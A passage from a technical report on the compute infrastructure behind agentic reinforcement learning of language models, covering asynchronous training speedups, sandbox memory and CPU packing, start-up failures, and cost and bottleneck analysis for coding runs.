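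Generators send much less data back to the trainer. A batch of 512 rollouts with 32,000 tokens each comes to about 130 megabytes, if each token takes four bytes and its probability another four. This is less than a five-thousandth of the size of the weights. The main difficulty with using a generator in a distant data centre is therefore sending it the weights. The trainer could send them less often, but a longer interval would require a lower learning rate, based on Song and colleagues' result. These calculations use nominal network speeds, and a real long-distance connection would be slower.

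### Measured gains

Piché and colleagues tested PipelineRL on 128 H100s, using 48 to generate rollouts and 80 to train a 7B model. They trained the model on 17,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 updates, and it reached the same reward about twice as fast as with conventional training at 32 updates per round. The speedup came from processing about twice as many rollouts per hour, since each rollout improved the model about as much as in conventional runs with 8 or 16 updates per round.

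The factor of two is partly an estimate. Piché and colleagues used PipelineRL to imitate a conventional system on fewer than 128 GPUs, then calculated how fast an efficient version would have been on all 128. In a separate simulation that gave both methods the same maximum lag, PipelineRL learned 1.5 times as fast.

*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), a report on a research agent with 4 billion weights, reports that its training system averaged 93.2% GPU utilization, compared with 45.2% for veRL, a widely used open-source framework. The agent's RL training used 32 A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Unlike PipelineRL, the system pauses generation during each update and frees GPU memory for the trainer. It avoids long waits by storing finished rollouts in a database, so the trainer can use them before the rest are done.

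A system with 93.2% GPU utilization would train about 2.1 times as fast as one with 45.2% if busy time were equally productive in both. That assumption is generous, because utilization usually means the share of time in which a GPU is running anything at all, so a GPU that is waiting for its own memory during generation still counts as busy. VeRL also has several modes, and its 45.2% applies to one configuration on one agentic workload.

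### Why the busiest GPUs need not train fastest

*Venus RL* explains why high utilization can slow training. Suppose four groups of rollouts each need four minutes of the generator's full capacity, and the trainer needs two complete groups for its next update. If the generator divides its time equally among them, all four groups finish at minute 16. If it works on two groups first, the trainer can start at minute 8, even though the generator is fully busy in both cases.

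Zhang and colleagues decide which groups to finish first using a small model with 0.6 billion weights, which predicts each rollout's remaining length while the rollout waits for a tool. Priority rollouts can interrupt the others, which use only spare capacity. Priority rollouts also keep their KV caches for longer, and the system can move them to less crowded GPUs. When a rollout is about to become too stale to use, the system moves it to the front so that the longest rollouts don't repeatedly lose their place.

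The 1.07- to 3.26-fold speedup over slime comes from agentic coding runs with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues used 32 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100), 16 for generation and 16 for training. They also replaced the priorities with a rule that filled every gap, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. Training was up to 95% faster with the priority rule.

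The three scheduling changes helped most with larger batches. On the 32B model, their combined speedup was only 1.10× at a batch size of 16. At a batch size of 64, the priorities alone gave a 1.42× speedup, protecting the caches raised it to 2.78×, and moving rollouts between GPUs raised it to 3.26×. With many rollouts competing for memory, the GPUs had been spending much of their time recomputing deleted caches, which a utilization counter would record as useful work.

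The extra speed did not appear to harm learning. In the setting where Zhang and colleagues report rewards, their system reached nearly the same reward as slime and RollFlash in a similar number of steps. The systems' own developers measured all of these gains, and they had good reason to choose workloads that suited their systems.

### What the speedups add up to

| System | Model and hardware | Compared with | Result |
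|---|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL | 7B, 128 H100 | Conventional training, partly estimated | About 2 times as fast to the same reward |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 4B, RL training on 32 A800 | veRL | 93.2% GPU utilization instead of 45.2% |
| Venus RL | 4B and 32B, 32 Hopper GPUs | slime, an existing RL framework | 1.07 to 3.26 times as fast |

PipelineRL's speedup of 2 and Venus RL's 3.26 can't be multiplied to predict a 6.5-fold speedup, because the two systems ran different tasks against different baselines and both recover some of the same lost time. If the GPUs in a run are already busy 45% of the time, eliminating all idle time can make the run at most 2.2 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from doing less work for the same training, for example by not recomputing caches.

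These results support the more modest claim that a poorly arranged run can waste half or more of its GPU time on long or agentic rollouts, and that better software can recover much of it. Developers with few GPUs gain a lot from such software, but so do competitors with more GPUs, because PipelineRL, slime and veRL are open source.

Better software also doesn't necessarily reduce the demand for GPUs. Chen and colleagues point out that efficiency determines how much RL a developer can run. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, longer attempts raised the performance the model could eventually reach, but getting most of the way there took four to five times as many GPU-hours. On a system twice as fast, longer attempts would take about two to two and a half times the GPU-hours that shorter attempts took on the slower system. The developer would then have a stronger reason to choose longer attempts,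 and switching to them would use more GPU-hours than before.

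## What CPU-based environments require

Asynchronous training keeps GPUs busy by giving them other rollouts to work on while some wait for tools. An agentic run therefore needs more rollouts in progress than the GPUs can process at once, and each rollout needs its own sandbox. When Zhang and colleagues limited a run to 320 sandboxes, training throughput fell to 81% of its unrestricted level. Lowering the limit by a fifth, to 256, reduced throughput by more than a third, to 51% of the unrestricted level.

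Most large runs use ordinary CPU servers for their sandboxes. These servers often run short of memory or fetch files too slowly while many of their cores are idle.

### The life of one sandbox

In the agentic version of the bug fix, the sandbox starts as an image, which is a packaged copy of the repository, the programming language and the libraries the code needs. Images take up a lot of space when every task has its own. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,400 programming tasks whose images fill 6 TB, or 2.5 GB per task.

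A server that doesn't already have the image has to fetch it over the network and write it to disk. For a batch of 32 problems with images of this size, fetching one copy of each moves 80 GB, which takes at least 64 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the batch has 512 rollouts and every sandbox fetches its own copy over that connection, the transfer takes at least 17 minutes.

The server then starts the sandbox by reserving memory, setting up a private file system and launching the first processes. These steps require CPU time and disk access, so sandboxes take longer to start when many start at once. On E2B, a widely used sandbox platform, Zhang and colleagues measured an average creation time of 8.1 seconds with 128 sandboxes and 29.6 seconds with 512.

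Once the sandbox is running, the model searches files, edits them and runs programs. These commands usually use CPU cores for a short time. In the container-based runs by Yuan and colleagues, the average exchange with the environment took about 0.2 seconds. While the GPUs generate the model's next action, the sandbox uses almost no CPU time, but its memory stays occupied because it has to keep the edited files and any running programs.

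When the model finishes, the tests run in the same sandbox because they have to check the files the model edited. Testing is usually the heaviest CPU work in the rollout. It took about 15 seconds in the same container-based runs and can often use several cores.

The server can then destroy the sandbox or reset it for another task. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework that keeps a pool of running environments and resets them between tasks. This avoids most of the start-up work when the tasks share an image. In software engineering, each task usually comes with its own repository, so the framework has to create those environments on demand.

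### Why memory runs out before CPU cores

A typical server in Zhang and colleagues' production cluster has 128 virtual CPUs (vCPUs, the units in which cloud companies divide up processor cores) and 400 GB of memory available for sandboxes. Each sandbox is entitled to 2 vCPUs and 4 GB, so 100 sandboxes reserve all the memory.

Those 100 sandboxes are allotted 200 vCPUs, 1.56 times as many as the server has. This does little harm, because few sandboxes compute at the same time, and when too many do, their commands just run more slowly. Memory is a stricter limit, because the server can't compress sandbox memory or move it to disk in this setup. Once the memory is full, the server can't create another sandbox.

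Most of the reserved memory is never used. On average, the sandboxes on a server occupied only about 8% of its memory. Operators still reserve far more because models do unexpected things during training. Chen and colleagues describe a model that creates a million files, which can use up all of a sandbox's memory.

This waste is expensive because sandboxes accounted for more than 60% of non-GPU production spending over three months, according to Zhang and colleagues. To reduce it, they decide whether a new sandbox fits based on how much memory the others actually use. This works because E2B assigns physical memory only when a sandbox first touches it, so the unused part of each 4 GB reservation is still free.

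The danger is that sandboxes already running may need more memory later. The server therefore leaves some room for growth and accepts a new sandbox only while memory use is below a threshold *T*:

T = 1 − α × (G_active + G_new) / M

M is the server's total memory for sandboxes, G_active is how much the running sandboxes will probably grow before the system can react, G_new is how much memory a new one needs to start, and α is a safety factor. If the running sandboxes are likely to grow by 20 GB, the new one needs 0.5 GB, and α is 1.5, then a 400 GB server has to keep about 31 GB free, so it accepts new sandboxes until memory use reaches about 92%.

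Memory growth is fairly easy to predict because sandboxes need most of their memory at the start, when they load libraries. The system estimates this initial need from earlier sandboxes with the same image. Later bursts are rare and mostly come from an agent installing a package. If memory runs out anyway, the system pauses every sandbox on the server and moves the largest one elsewhere, repeating this until the rest fit. Each move takes about 2.7 seconds.

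The second saving comes from GRPO, where all the rollouts in a group start from the same image, so much of their memory is identical. Zhang and colleagues let the rollouts' sandboxes share one read-only copy of that memory. When a sandbox changes part of it, the server makes a private copy of just that part, so the change doesn't affect the others.

| Method | Sandboxes on one 400 GB server | Reduction in servers needed† |
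|---|---|---|
| Reserve each sandbox's full 4 GB | 100 | – |
| Admit sandboxes by actual memory use | 743 | 87% |
| Also share identical memory | 905 | 89% |

The last column (†) is derived from the number of sandboxes per server. It explains the paper's claim of up to 89% lower environment costs, which matches the reduction in servers. Nearly all of the saving comes from counting actual use, and sharing adds only two or three percentage points. Sharing may save even less in practice, because every sandbox in the test came from a single image, whereas in a real batch only rollouts of the same problem would normally share one. If sandboxes make up 60% of non-GPU spending, an 87% saving on them would cut total non-GPU spending by about half.

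Packing sandboxes this densely also makes them slow to pause and resume. With 512 sandboxes on E2B, pausing one took about 52 seconds on average and resuming it took 36, with or without the new memory management. These delays matter for systems that pause rollouts and continue them in a later batch.

### Idle cores between commands

Xiao and colleagues found that coding agents at Xiaomi used their environments for an average of only 47% of their lifetime, counting the final tests. The CPU cores reserved for the environments were idle the rest of the time. Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many servers, sets each container's CPU allocation when it starts the container, so other rollouts can't easily use the idle cores.

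Xiao and colleagues' system, ARL-Tangram, assigns cores to a container just before each command and takes them back when the command ends. The container keeps its memory throughout. ARL-Tangram also gives tests more cores when some are free. Most test suites in existing datasets run on one core, so the researchers changed the test commands to run in parallel on up to 32 cores.

Commands finished 9 times as fast as under Kubernetes on the same hardware, and final tests 2.8 times as fast, counting time spent waiting for a core. Together, commands and tests took less than a quarter as long, and whole training steps became 1.4 times as fast. This implies that commands and tests had taken up about 37% of each step under Kubernetes, if none of that time overlapped with other work.

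Two larger gains reported in the same paper have little to do with CPUs. Training sped up the most, by 1.5 times, for an agent that searches the web, where the system prevented failures by keeping requests within the limits of outside services. The largest resource saving, 71.2%, appears to refer to GPUs. With ten models scoring rollouts, the system needed 29% as many GPUs as when each model had its own. Strict RLVR doesn't use such models because a program scores the rollouts.

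Sharing cores helps until the cores are very busy. When Xiao and colleagues raised the number of rollouts in a batch by a fifth, from 1,280 to 1,536, the share of action time spent waiting for cores rose from about 1.5% to about 26%.

The 47% figure also suggests that CPU capacity limits how much memory savings can help. If every environment used one vCPU for 47% of the time, 272 environments would keep all 128 vCPUs of Zhang and colleagues' server busy, and their 905 sandboxes would need about 425 vCPUs. They argue that 905 is workable because sandboxes are mostly idle. That may be true of their workload, but a busier workload would run out of CPU cores long before memory. The 47% probably overstates how much computing the agents did, since a command can also spend time waiting for a disk or a network.

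The amount of memory per core matters too. Xiao and colleagues say it is acceptable to hold memory between commands because modern clusters have plenty. Their servers have 2.4 terabytes for 256 cores, or about 9.4 GB per core. The server that Zhang and colleagues describe has 4 GB per vCPU, and a vCPU is often only half a core. A developer that runs out of memory before processors could buy servers with more memory instead of more processors.

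Better scheduling can help even when the number of sandboxes stays the same. Luo and colleagues set separate limits on how many rollouts can prepare an environment and how many can run at once. When the two limits were equal, rollouts with a finished environment often had to wait to start. Raising only the limit on running rollouts increased output from 147 to 410 tokens a second, with no additional environments in memory. The size of this 2.8-fold gain depends on how poorly the original limits suited the workload, but it required no extra hardware.

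### Slow and failed starts

A sandbox that starts slowly can delay a whole batch. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for training a model with 8 billion parameters on software-engineering tasks, using 32 H800 GPUs and 128 rollouts per batch. Five iterations without failures averaged 366 seconds each. Generation took 54% of that time, training 23%, and starting the environments 15%, or about 55 seconds.

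In five iterations where some environments timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time. During these iterations, the GPUs mainly waited for sandboxes, although generation is normally the slowest part of a run. Gao and colleagues attribute the worst delays to servers downloading many images at once and to containers competing for CPU time and disk access as they start.

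Slow environments delay rollouts more when the system handles a batch in lockstep, because every rollout has to wait for the slowest environment to respond before the GPUs generate the next action for any of them. In the same small run, this waiting lengthened rollouts by up to 21.3% compared with an ideal schedule. The system can instead let each rollout continue as soon as its own environment responds. In a test that added artificial delays averaging 10 seconds to each exchange, independent rollouts made training 1.23 times as fast when the delays varied little and 2.27 times as fast when they varied a lot.

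These measurements come from small experiments, but the researchers, many of them at Alibaba, also report on a production run with more than 3,000 GPUs. Long start-up failures affected 7 of its 60 iterations. Image downloads were the main cause, so the engineers kept copies in an internal registry and in caches close to the servers. More than 99.99% of environments then started successfully, nearly all within a minute.

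Large batches need sandboxes that start very reliably. If 1% of sandbox starts fail independently, a batch of 512 rollouts has a 99.4% chance of at least one failure. If 0.01% fail, the chance is 5%. Real failures tend to happen together because one overloaded network affects many sandboxes. At the same failure rate, fewer batches would therefore be affected, but each would lose more rollouts.

Gao and colleagues also oversample rollouts, running each extra one in a separate environment. This made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast in a test on mathematics with tools. Oversampling protects the run from slow or broken environments, but the servers have to hold more sandboxes and therefore need more memory. The image caches solved most of the start-up problem with storage and networking, without additional processors for the sandboxes.

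### Failed starts caused by an account limit

Chen and colleagues had a similar problem for a different reason. They were training Qwen3-235B on coding tasks, running the model on GB300s and renting sandboxes from Modal, the infrastructure company that employs Liu, Frye and Walters. To increase the number of rollouts generated at once, they tried values between 96 and 960, with at least one sandbox per rollout.

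At 960 rollouts, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. The run went back to 96, which made generation inefficient because each batch gave the GPUs too little work. Later stages used 256 and then 360 rollouts.

A limit on the resources that Chen and colleagues' Modal account could use caused these failures, although the symptoms look like a shortage of CPU servers. During training, the team suspected that they were using Modal's software incorrectly, but they couldn't find the cause. They identified the limit afterwards with Modal's help, and large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably once Modal raised it.

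Modal had given them free credits and had an obvious interest in showing that its service was not at fault. The explanation is still convincing because they repeated the test after the limit changed and published the code. The episode shows how much a lack of sandboxes can slow a run, but it is not evidence that processors were scarce.

They had similar trouble with a second provider, Prime Intellect, whose sandbox service was still in beta. Sandboxes left over from earlier work used up their quota, and some runs failed because the account had run out of credit. Many of these faults could have been found before the run started, but they often appeared after the GPUs had done hours of work.

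### Sandboxes without containers

Some tasks don't need a container. Yuan and colleagues built a lighter sandbox for Python projects. It gives each task a private directory and uses Linux features to hide the rest of the machine. Tasks that need the same version of Python share one installed copy, so each task adds only its own repository and libraries, typically about 100 MB.

They compared these lighter sandboxes with Docker, the most common container software, by training small models on software-engineering tasks with eight B200 GPUs. Docker ran on a separate server with 32 CPU cores. The sandboxes ran on the GPU server itself, where they could also use up to 32 cores.

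| | Docker containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for SWE-smith (50,000 tasks) | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Preparation time, 128 sandboxes, 3B model | 89 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Rollout time, 128 sandboxes, 3B model | 367 seconds | 273 seconds |
| Preparation time, 256 sandboxes on one server | 124 seconds | 116 seconds |
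| Rollout time, 256 sandboxes on one server | 431 seconds | 551 seconds |
| 7B model's score on SWE-bench Verified after RL | 12.4% | 11.8% |

The storage saving is about 95% on SWE-smith but 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-smith figure may be too high, because only about 20,000 of its tasks worked with the standard installation commands, and Yuan and colleagues dropped the others. If the 13.5 GB covers only those 20,000, the saving per task is smaller than the table shows.

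With 128 sandboxes, preparation took about a quarter as long as with Docker. The main limit is the disk, because the server has to unpack every task's files before the model can start. The system therefore restricts how many tasks it unpacks at once. For example, if a disk can read and write 2,000 MB a second and each task uses 100 MB a second, the system can unpack 20 tasks at once.

With 256 sandboxes on one server, this advantage almost disappeared, and rollouts took 28% longer than with Docker. The sandboxes were competing for the disk and CPU cores. Spreading them over two servers reduced rollout time to 259 seconds, compared with 416 seconds for Docker.

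The models learned about equally well with both methods. The differences were less than a percentage point on 500 tasks, which is too small to show that either method is better. The experiments covered only models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

The lighter sandbox also provides weaker protection. Yuan and colleagues say it is less suitable for untrusted or malicious code and for tasks that change the operating system. A model in training writes and runs code that nobody has reviewed, so a developer training a very capable model may have good reason to pay for full virtual machines. A university group with one GPU server and simple Python tasks doesn't need a separate CPU server if it uses the lighter sandbox.

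### How many CPUs a training run needs

Published systems give a rough idea of the ratio of CPU cores to GPUs. Xiao and colleagues used 15 servers with 256 cores each alongside a cluster of up to 384 GPUs, or about 10 cores per GPU at full size. Yuan and colleagues allowed 32 cores for eight GPUs, or 4 per GPU. These ratios reflect the hardware available to the researchers, which may be more than their runs needed.

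GPU servers also have CPUs. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight-GPU machines with 180 CPU cores each, and Yuan and colleagues used one with 184, which is about 23 cores per GPU in both cases. Some of those cores must supply the GPUs with data, but in a small run the rest may be enough for the sandboxes.

The number of sandboxes per server affects the ratio more than any other figure here. By the earlier memory calculation, eight H200s can hold 63 full-length rollouts of Qwen3-235B, so 1,000 H200s can hold about 7,900. The table shows how many 128-vCPU servers those rollouts would need if each rollout had its own sandbox.

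| Sandboxes per server | Servers for 7,900 sandboxes† | vCPUs per generator GPU† |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with full memory reservations | 79 | 10 |
| 272, if each uses one vCPU 47% of the time | 30 | 3.8 |
| 743, if sandboxes are mostly idle | 11 | 1.4 |

The same run could therefore appear to need 1.4 or 10 vCPUs per GPU, depending on its software and on how busy its sandboxes are. The real number of sandboxes would often be higher, because many rollouts are shorter than the maximum and rollouts waiting for a tool need a sandbox even when not using a GPU.

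This helps explain why CPUs are reported to be scarce even though measurements show them idle. A developer that reserves 4 GB for every sandbox has to rent or buy 79 servers, even if their cores and most of their memory go unused most of the time. Wong and Patel report a shortage of CPUs at leading laboratories. That shortage could be real, but it could also shrink considerably if those laboratories ran more sandboxes on each server.

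### What a faster CPU would change

NVIDIA makes the opposite case in a post promoting its server CPU, Vera. It argues that CPU time adds up as agents take more steps and call more tools, which makes the CPU "part of the critical path". Vera has 88 cores and up to 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. By the company's own measurements, it runs agents' sandboxes more than 1.8 times as fast as "the latest x86 CPU", the type Intel and AMD sell.

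This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The post doesn't name the competing processor and includes a note that the results may change. The comparison also assumes a fully loaded CPU, which is the right test for a server whose cores are all busy but of little use for one that is full because its memory is reserved.

Xiaomi's figures give a sense of the possible benefit. If commands and tests take 47% of a rollout and become 1.8 times as fast, the rollout finishes about 1.26 times as fast. This assumes all of the 47% depends on processor speed, but downloads, disk access and requests to websites would not speed up by the same amount. In an asynchronous run limited by generation, the GPUs already work on other rollouts during the wait, so training could speed up by much less or not at all.

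Faster cores become more useful once a developer has fixed the memory problem. Commands seldom compete for a core when a 128-vCPU server runs 100 sandboxes, but they often would with 743, and a processor that finished each command sooner could then support more sandboxes. Vera may also save electricity. NVIDIA says Vera's memory typically draws less than 30 watts, compared with well over 100 for ordinary server memory. The saving would matter most in a data centre short of power.

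### Demand from training and from agents in use

Agents also need sandboxes after training, when customers use them to write code or analyse data. NVIDIA discusses both uses together and does not estimate how much CPU demand comes from each. Wong and Patel describe a 48-megawatt building at OpenAI's site, but its size alone is not enough to determine what the machines are doing.

In training, the number of sandboxes needed depends on how many rollouts are in progress, which depends on the generator's GPU memory. A developer that doubles its generator will therefore need roughly twice as many sandboxes. Demand from agents in use depends on how many people use them and how long each session stays open. A customer's sandbox may have to wait for the customer as well as the model, so it could hold memory for longer while using even less CPU time.

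Training demand is also more uneven. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of calls to outside resources varied up to 1,000-fold during two of their workloads, a web-search agent and a form of distillation. A developer that buys enough servers for the peak will leave many of them idle at other times, unless several training runs or customer services can share them.

Some of the savings are easier to achieve in training than when running agents for customers. Rollouts in the same group start from identical files, so their sandboxes can share more memory than those of customers' agents, which work on different files. A training run can also discard a failed rollout with little harm, whereas a customer would notice the failure.

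The evidence supports the claim that agentic RL creates substantial demand for CPU servers, but it doesn't establish that RL is the main reason for a shortage. As a first guess, a laboratory's sandbox demand might split between training and customers in the same proportion as the GPUs that run agents for each. RL would then account for only about a third of sandbox demand at a laboratory that uses twice as many GPUs to serve customers' agents as to generate agentic rollouts.

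## How to tell which resource limits a run

A few averages from a run's logs are usually enough to tell whether it lacks GPUs, CPUs or something else. Chen and colleagues treat an RL system as a queue. The generator adds scored rollouts, called samples, and the trainer removes them. In symbols:

useful samples per second = min(trainer rate, a × generator rate)

generator rate = N / T

N is the number of rollouts in progress. T is the average time from the start of a rollout to its reward, including starting the sandbox, generating tokens, and running commands and tests. The acceptance rate, a, is the share of rollouts left for the trainer after the system drops failed, stale and zero-advantage ones.

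The smaller of the two rates limits the run, so raising the other doesn't help. N and T also depend on each other. Starting more rollouts raises output while the GPUs have spare capacity. Once the GPUs are full, each token takes longer, so T rises with N, and the extra rollouts require more sandboxes and increase staleness without raising output.

### How many sandboxes a run needs

The second equation is a form of Little's law, a result from queueing theory. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If two rollouts start every second and each takes 600 seconds, 1,200 are in progress at any moment. With one sandbox per rollout, the run needs 1,200 sandboxes.

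Little's law also applies to part of a rollout. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service, which runs the final tests in a second, clean sandbox. If those tests take 40 seconds and two rollouts reach them each second, they require another 80 sandboxes.

These are averages, but demand comes in bursts. In one group of Amazon's runs, the trainers requested an average of 1.8 new sandboxes a second, but 132 in a single second when two runs started together. A developer whose quota equals the average will often reach that limit.

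### The cost of a coding run

The following example uses a hypothetical agentic coding run:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 192 H200s generating, 64 training |
| Rollouts in progress | 1,200, each with its own sandbox |
| Time per rollout | 480 seconds generating, 120 seconds in the sandbox |
| Acceptance rate | 70% |
| Trainer's maximum rate | 2 samples a second |
| Sandbox size | 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB of memory |
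| GPU price | $5.40 per GPU-hour |
| CPU price | $0.015 per vCPU-hour and $0.0045 per GiB-hour |

The GPU numbers match Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-235B run, whose generator could hold about 1,500 full-length rollouts. The sandbox size is Amazon's usual one. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model, and the 80% assumed here falls within that range. The GPU price comes from *AI Cloud pricing*, the price list of Nebius, a cloud company that rents out both GPUs and CPUs. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the company's CPU and memory rates from October 2026.

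The generator finishes 1,200 / 600 = 2 rollouts a second, of which 1.4 are useful. The trainer could process 2 useful ones a second, so it waits 30% of the time. The GPUs cost $1,382 an hour and the sandboxes $79, so CPUs account for 5.4% of the total. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as GPUs in three groups of production runs, so the example may slightly overstate the CPU share.

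| Case | Time per rollout | Rollouts in progress | Useful samples per second | CPU share of cost | Cost per 1,000 useful samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 600 s | 1,200 | 1.40 | 5.4% | $290 |
| Tool time doubles, same number of rollouts | 720 s | 1,200 | 1.17 | 5.4% | $348 |
| Tool time doubles, more rollouts | 720 s | 1,440 | 1.40 | 6.4% | $293 |
| Generation twice as fast | 360 s | 1,030 | 2.00 | 4.7% | $201 |

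If tool time doubles and the developer changes nothing, the CPU share stays at 5.4% but output falls by 17%. The real loss would be a little smaller, because each rollout generates tokens faster when fewer are generating at once. Adding 240 rollouts and their sandboxes restores the original output for $16 an hour. This works because the GPUs still have about 960 rollouts to generate at any moment and can hold the caches of the other 480 while they wait.

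Doubling generation speed raises useful output by only 43%, because the trainer becomes the limit. Moving one eight-GPU server from generation to training would raise the gain to about 60%. The run also needs fewer sandboxes, since each rollout finishes sooner, but each sandbox is busy more of the time. If a sandbox keeps one vCPU working whenever the model isn't generating, the number of busy vCPUs rises from 240 to about 340.

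In the original run, those 240 busy vCPUs are 10% of the 2,400 that the sandboxes reserve. Yan and colleagues measured a similar share, 10.5%, in a sample of 198 sandboxes, which used only 1.9% of their reserved memory. The team doesn't overcommit either resource, so a server runs out of unreserved memory before it runs out of unreserved CPU. One type of 96-vCPU Amazon server has enough CPU for 46 such sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. The 1,200 sandboxes would therefore need 58 of these servers, although 27 would have enough CPU.

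The CPU share also depends on who supplies the hardware and when. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* explains that E2B charges for allocated vCPUs and memory, even if they go unused. At the rates in Huynh's *E2B Pricing Explained*, each sandbox would cost $0.23 an hour instead of $0.066, and the CPU share would rise to 17%. A run this size would need an enterprise contract, so the real price could differ.

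Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that H200 rental prices rose 160% from January to the autumn of 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, CPUs would account for 13% of the original run's cost.

### Mathematics and slow simulations

For mathematics problems with known answers, the CPU share is close to zero. If checking an answer takes a tenth of a second and the generator finishes four answers a second, checking keeps an average of 0.4 cores busy, by Little's law. Nebius includes 16 vCPUs with every H200 it rents, so the GPU servers can do this work at no extra cost. Almost any increase in output has to come from GPUs, better use of them, or problems that produce more mixed groups.

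A slow environment can greatly reduce a run's output. Suppose each rollout takes 480 seconds to generate and then needs a 30-minute software build or physics simulation in a sandbox with 8 vCPUs and 32 GiB. T is then 2,280 seconds. With 1,200 rollouts in progress, the run produces 0.37 useful samples a second, about a quarter of the coding run's output. Only about 250 of those rollouts are generating at any moment.

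Restoring the rate of 1.4 useful samples a second requires 4,560 concurrent rollouts. Their sandboxes cost $1,204 an hour, or 47% of the total. The cores are busy most of the time in this run, so packing more sandboxes onto each server would save much less than in the coding run.

Memory is also an obstacle. If the model has to continue after the simulation, the generator needs the caches of all 4,560 rollouts, three times as many as fit in GPU memory, so it would have to store them elsewhere or recompute them. With 512 samples per update, the average rollout would also span about six updates instead of one or two. Splitting each simulation across more cores would help with both problems if the program can run in parallel. The total core time would stay about the same, but each rollout would finish sooner and hold its memory for less time.

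### When a cheap resource stalls an expensive one

In the coding run, each sandbox costs 6.6 cents an hour and supports $1.15 of GPU time. If the developer can get only 960 of the 1,200 sandboxes, the CPU bill falls by $16 an hour, but output falls by a fifth, which wastes about $276 of GPU time an hour.

The actual loss can be larger than the equation gives, because the equation uses averages and leaves out the extra delay from stragglers. When Zhang and colleagues removed a fifth of their sandboxes, they lost more than a third of their throughput.

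Yan and colleagues caused a similar stall when they tried to save time by keeping a pool of sandboxes ready for the final tests. They capped the pool at 32 and added new sandboxes at only 0.3 a second, so about half of the rollouts had to wait for one, typically for 39 seconds. Waiting for test sandboxes took 13.3% of the time per training step, compared with 4.5–6.8% when the system created each one on request.

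A larger pool of ready sandboxes nearly eliminated the wait but did not clearly speed up training. In three pairs of runs, it cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but raised reserved vCPU-hours to 2.46 times their original level. After the first step, training steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but the 95% interval ran from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Ready sandboxes may still be worth buying when starts are very slow. At Amazon, other rollouts could fill most of the waiting time.

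### Signs and remedies

| Sign | More GPUs | More CPUs or server memory | Better software | Better tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer waits while the generator's GPUs are full | Yes, for generation | No | Yes, faster inference or a different GPU split | Only if many groups have zero advantage |
| The queue ages, so samples are increasingly stale | Yes, for training | No | Yes, a more efficient trainer or a different GPU split | No |
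| The generator's GPUs are idle | No | Yes, if sandboxes have run out or their cores are full | Yes, more rollouts in progress | No |
| Sandboxes start slowly | No | Only if the servers are full | Yes, image caches, snapshots and paced requests | No |
| Many groups have zero advantage | Little, since most of the extra rollouts would be useless too | No | Partly, by stopping useless groups early | Yes |

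A trainer waiting for data is the most common sign of a bottleneck but the least informative, because slow generation, slow sandboxes and unsuitable tasks all cause it. In three of the four groups of runs at Amazon, the trainer spent 65–78% of its time waiting for data. To find out why, Yan and colleagues identified the rollout that ended each wait across 3,734 training steps and measured what that rollout had been doing during the wait.

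Getting a sandbox for the rollout itself took at most 0.9% of step time, and running the tests took 8–11%, or 38% in runs that used two test suites. The trainer waited most of the time, but sandbox starts were only a minor cause. Most of these runs gave the trainer as many GPUs as the generator, so moving some of the trainer's GPUs to generation would probably have shortened the wait. Yan and colleagues caution that removing one delay may change which rollout finishes next, so a delay's share of step time isn't necessarily the time that removing it would save.

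Changing the GPU split is often the easiest remedy. In the coding run, moving two eight-GPU servers from training to generation would raise output from 1.4 to 1.5 samples a second, if the trainer still fits in the memory of 48 GPUs. Software can also move GPUs between training and generation automatically. verl's *Dynamic Resource Scheduling for Fully-Async Training* describes a feature that keeps inactive copies of the generator on the trainer's GPUs and activates them when the trainer would otherwise be idle. By default, it returns the GPUs to training once the queue holds 30% of the samples needed. This feature would raise the coding run's output by at most about 8%, because the trainer has only a quarter of the GPUs and is busy most of the time.

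If samples are ageing in the queue, the opposite change is needed, because a longer queue would only make them older. The *Async Training & Partial Rollout* guide for OpenRLHF, another open-source framework, recommends starting with the shortest queue and lengthening it only if generation is holding up training. It also advises checking first that the model learns in synchronous mode, since asynchronous training can hide other mistakes.

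Idle generator GPUs usually mean too many rollouts are waiting for tools or sandboxes. Luo and colleagues fixed one such case just by running more rollouts at once. They also cut the time per step from 1,164 seconds to 572 by moving generation and training from shared GPUs to separate ones and running them asynchronously.

If sandboxes start slowly while the servers have free memory, buying more servers won't help. The delay may come from image downloads, an account limit or the cluster's control software. At Amazon, when 1,000 sandboxes started under the default scheduler, up to 65 landed on the same server, and 254 initially failed to get a network address. Spreading them out, with at most three per server, eliminated these failures, and the 99th-percentile start time fell from 57 seconds to 8. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, avoids most start-up work by saving a snapshot of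 every task's sandbox before training, so a new sandbox resumes in seconds.

*BunshinRL* (2026) reduces memory use and waiting by copying live sandboxes, so that rollouts share memory, and by caching or anticipating some tool calls. It reports up to 43% lower peak memory and 23% shorter rollouts. Faster tools could not shorten the coding run's rollouts by 23%, because even instant tools would shorten them by only 20%.

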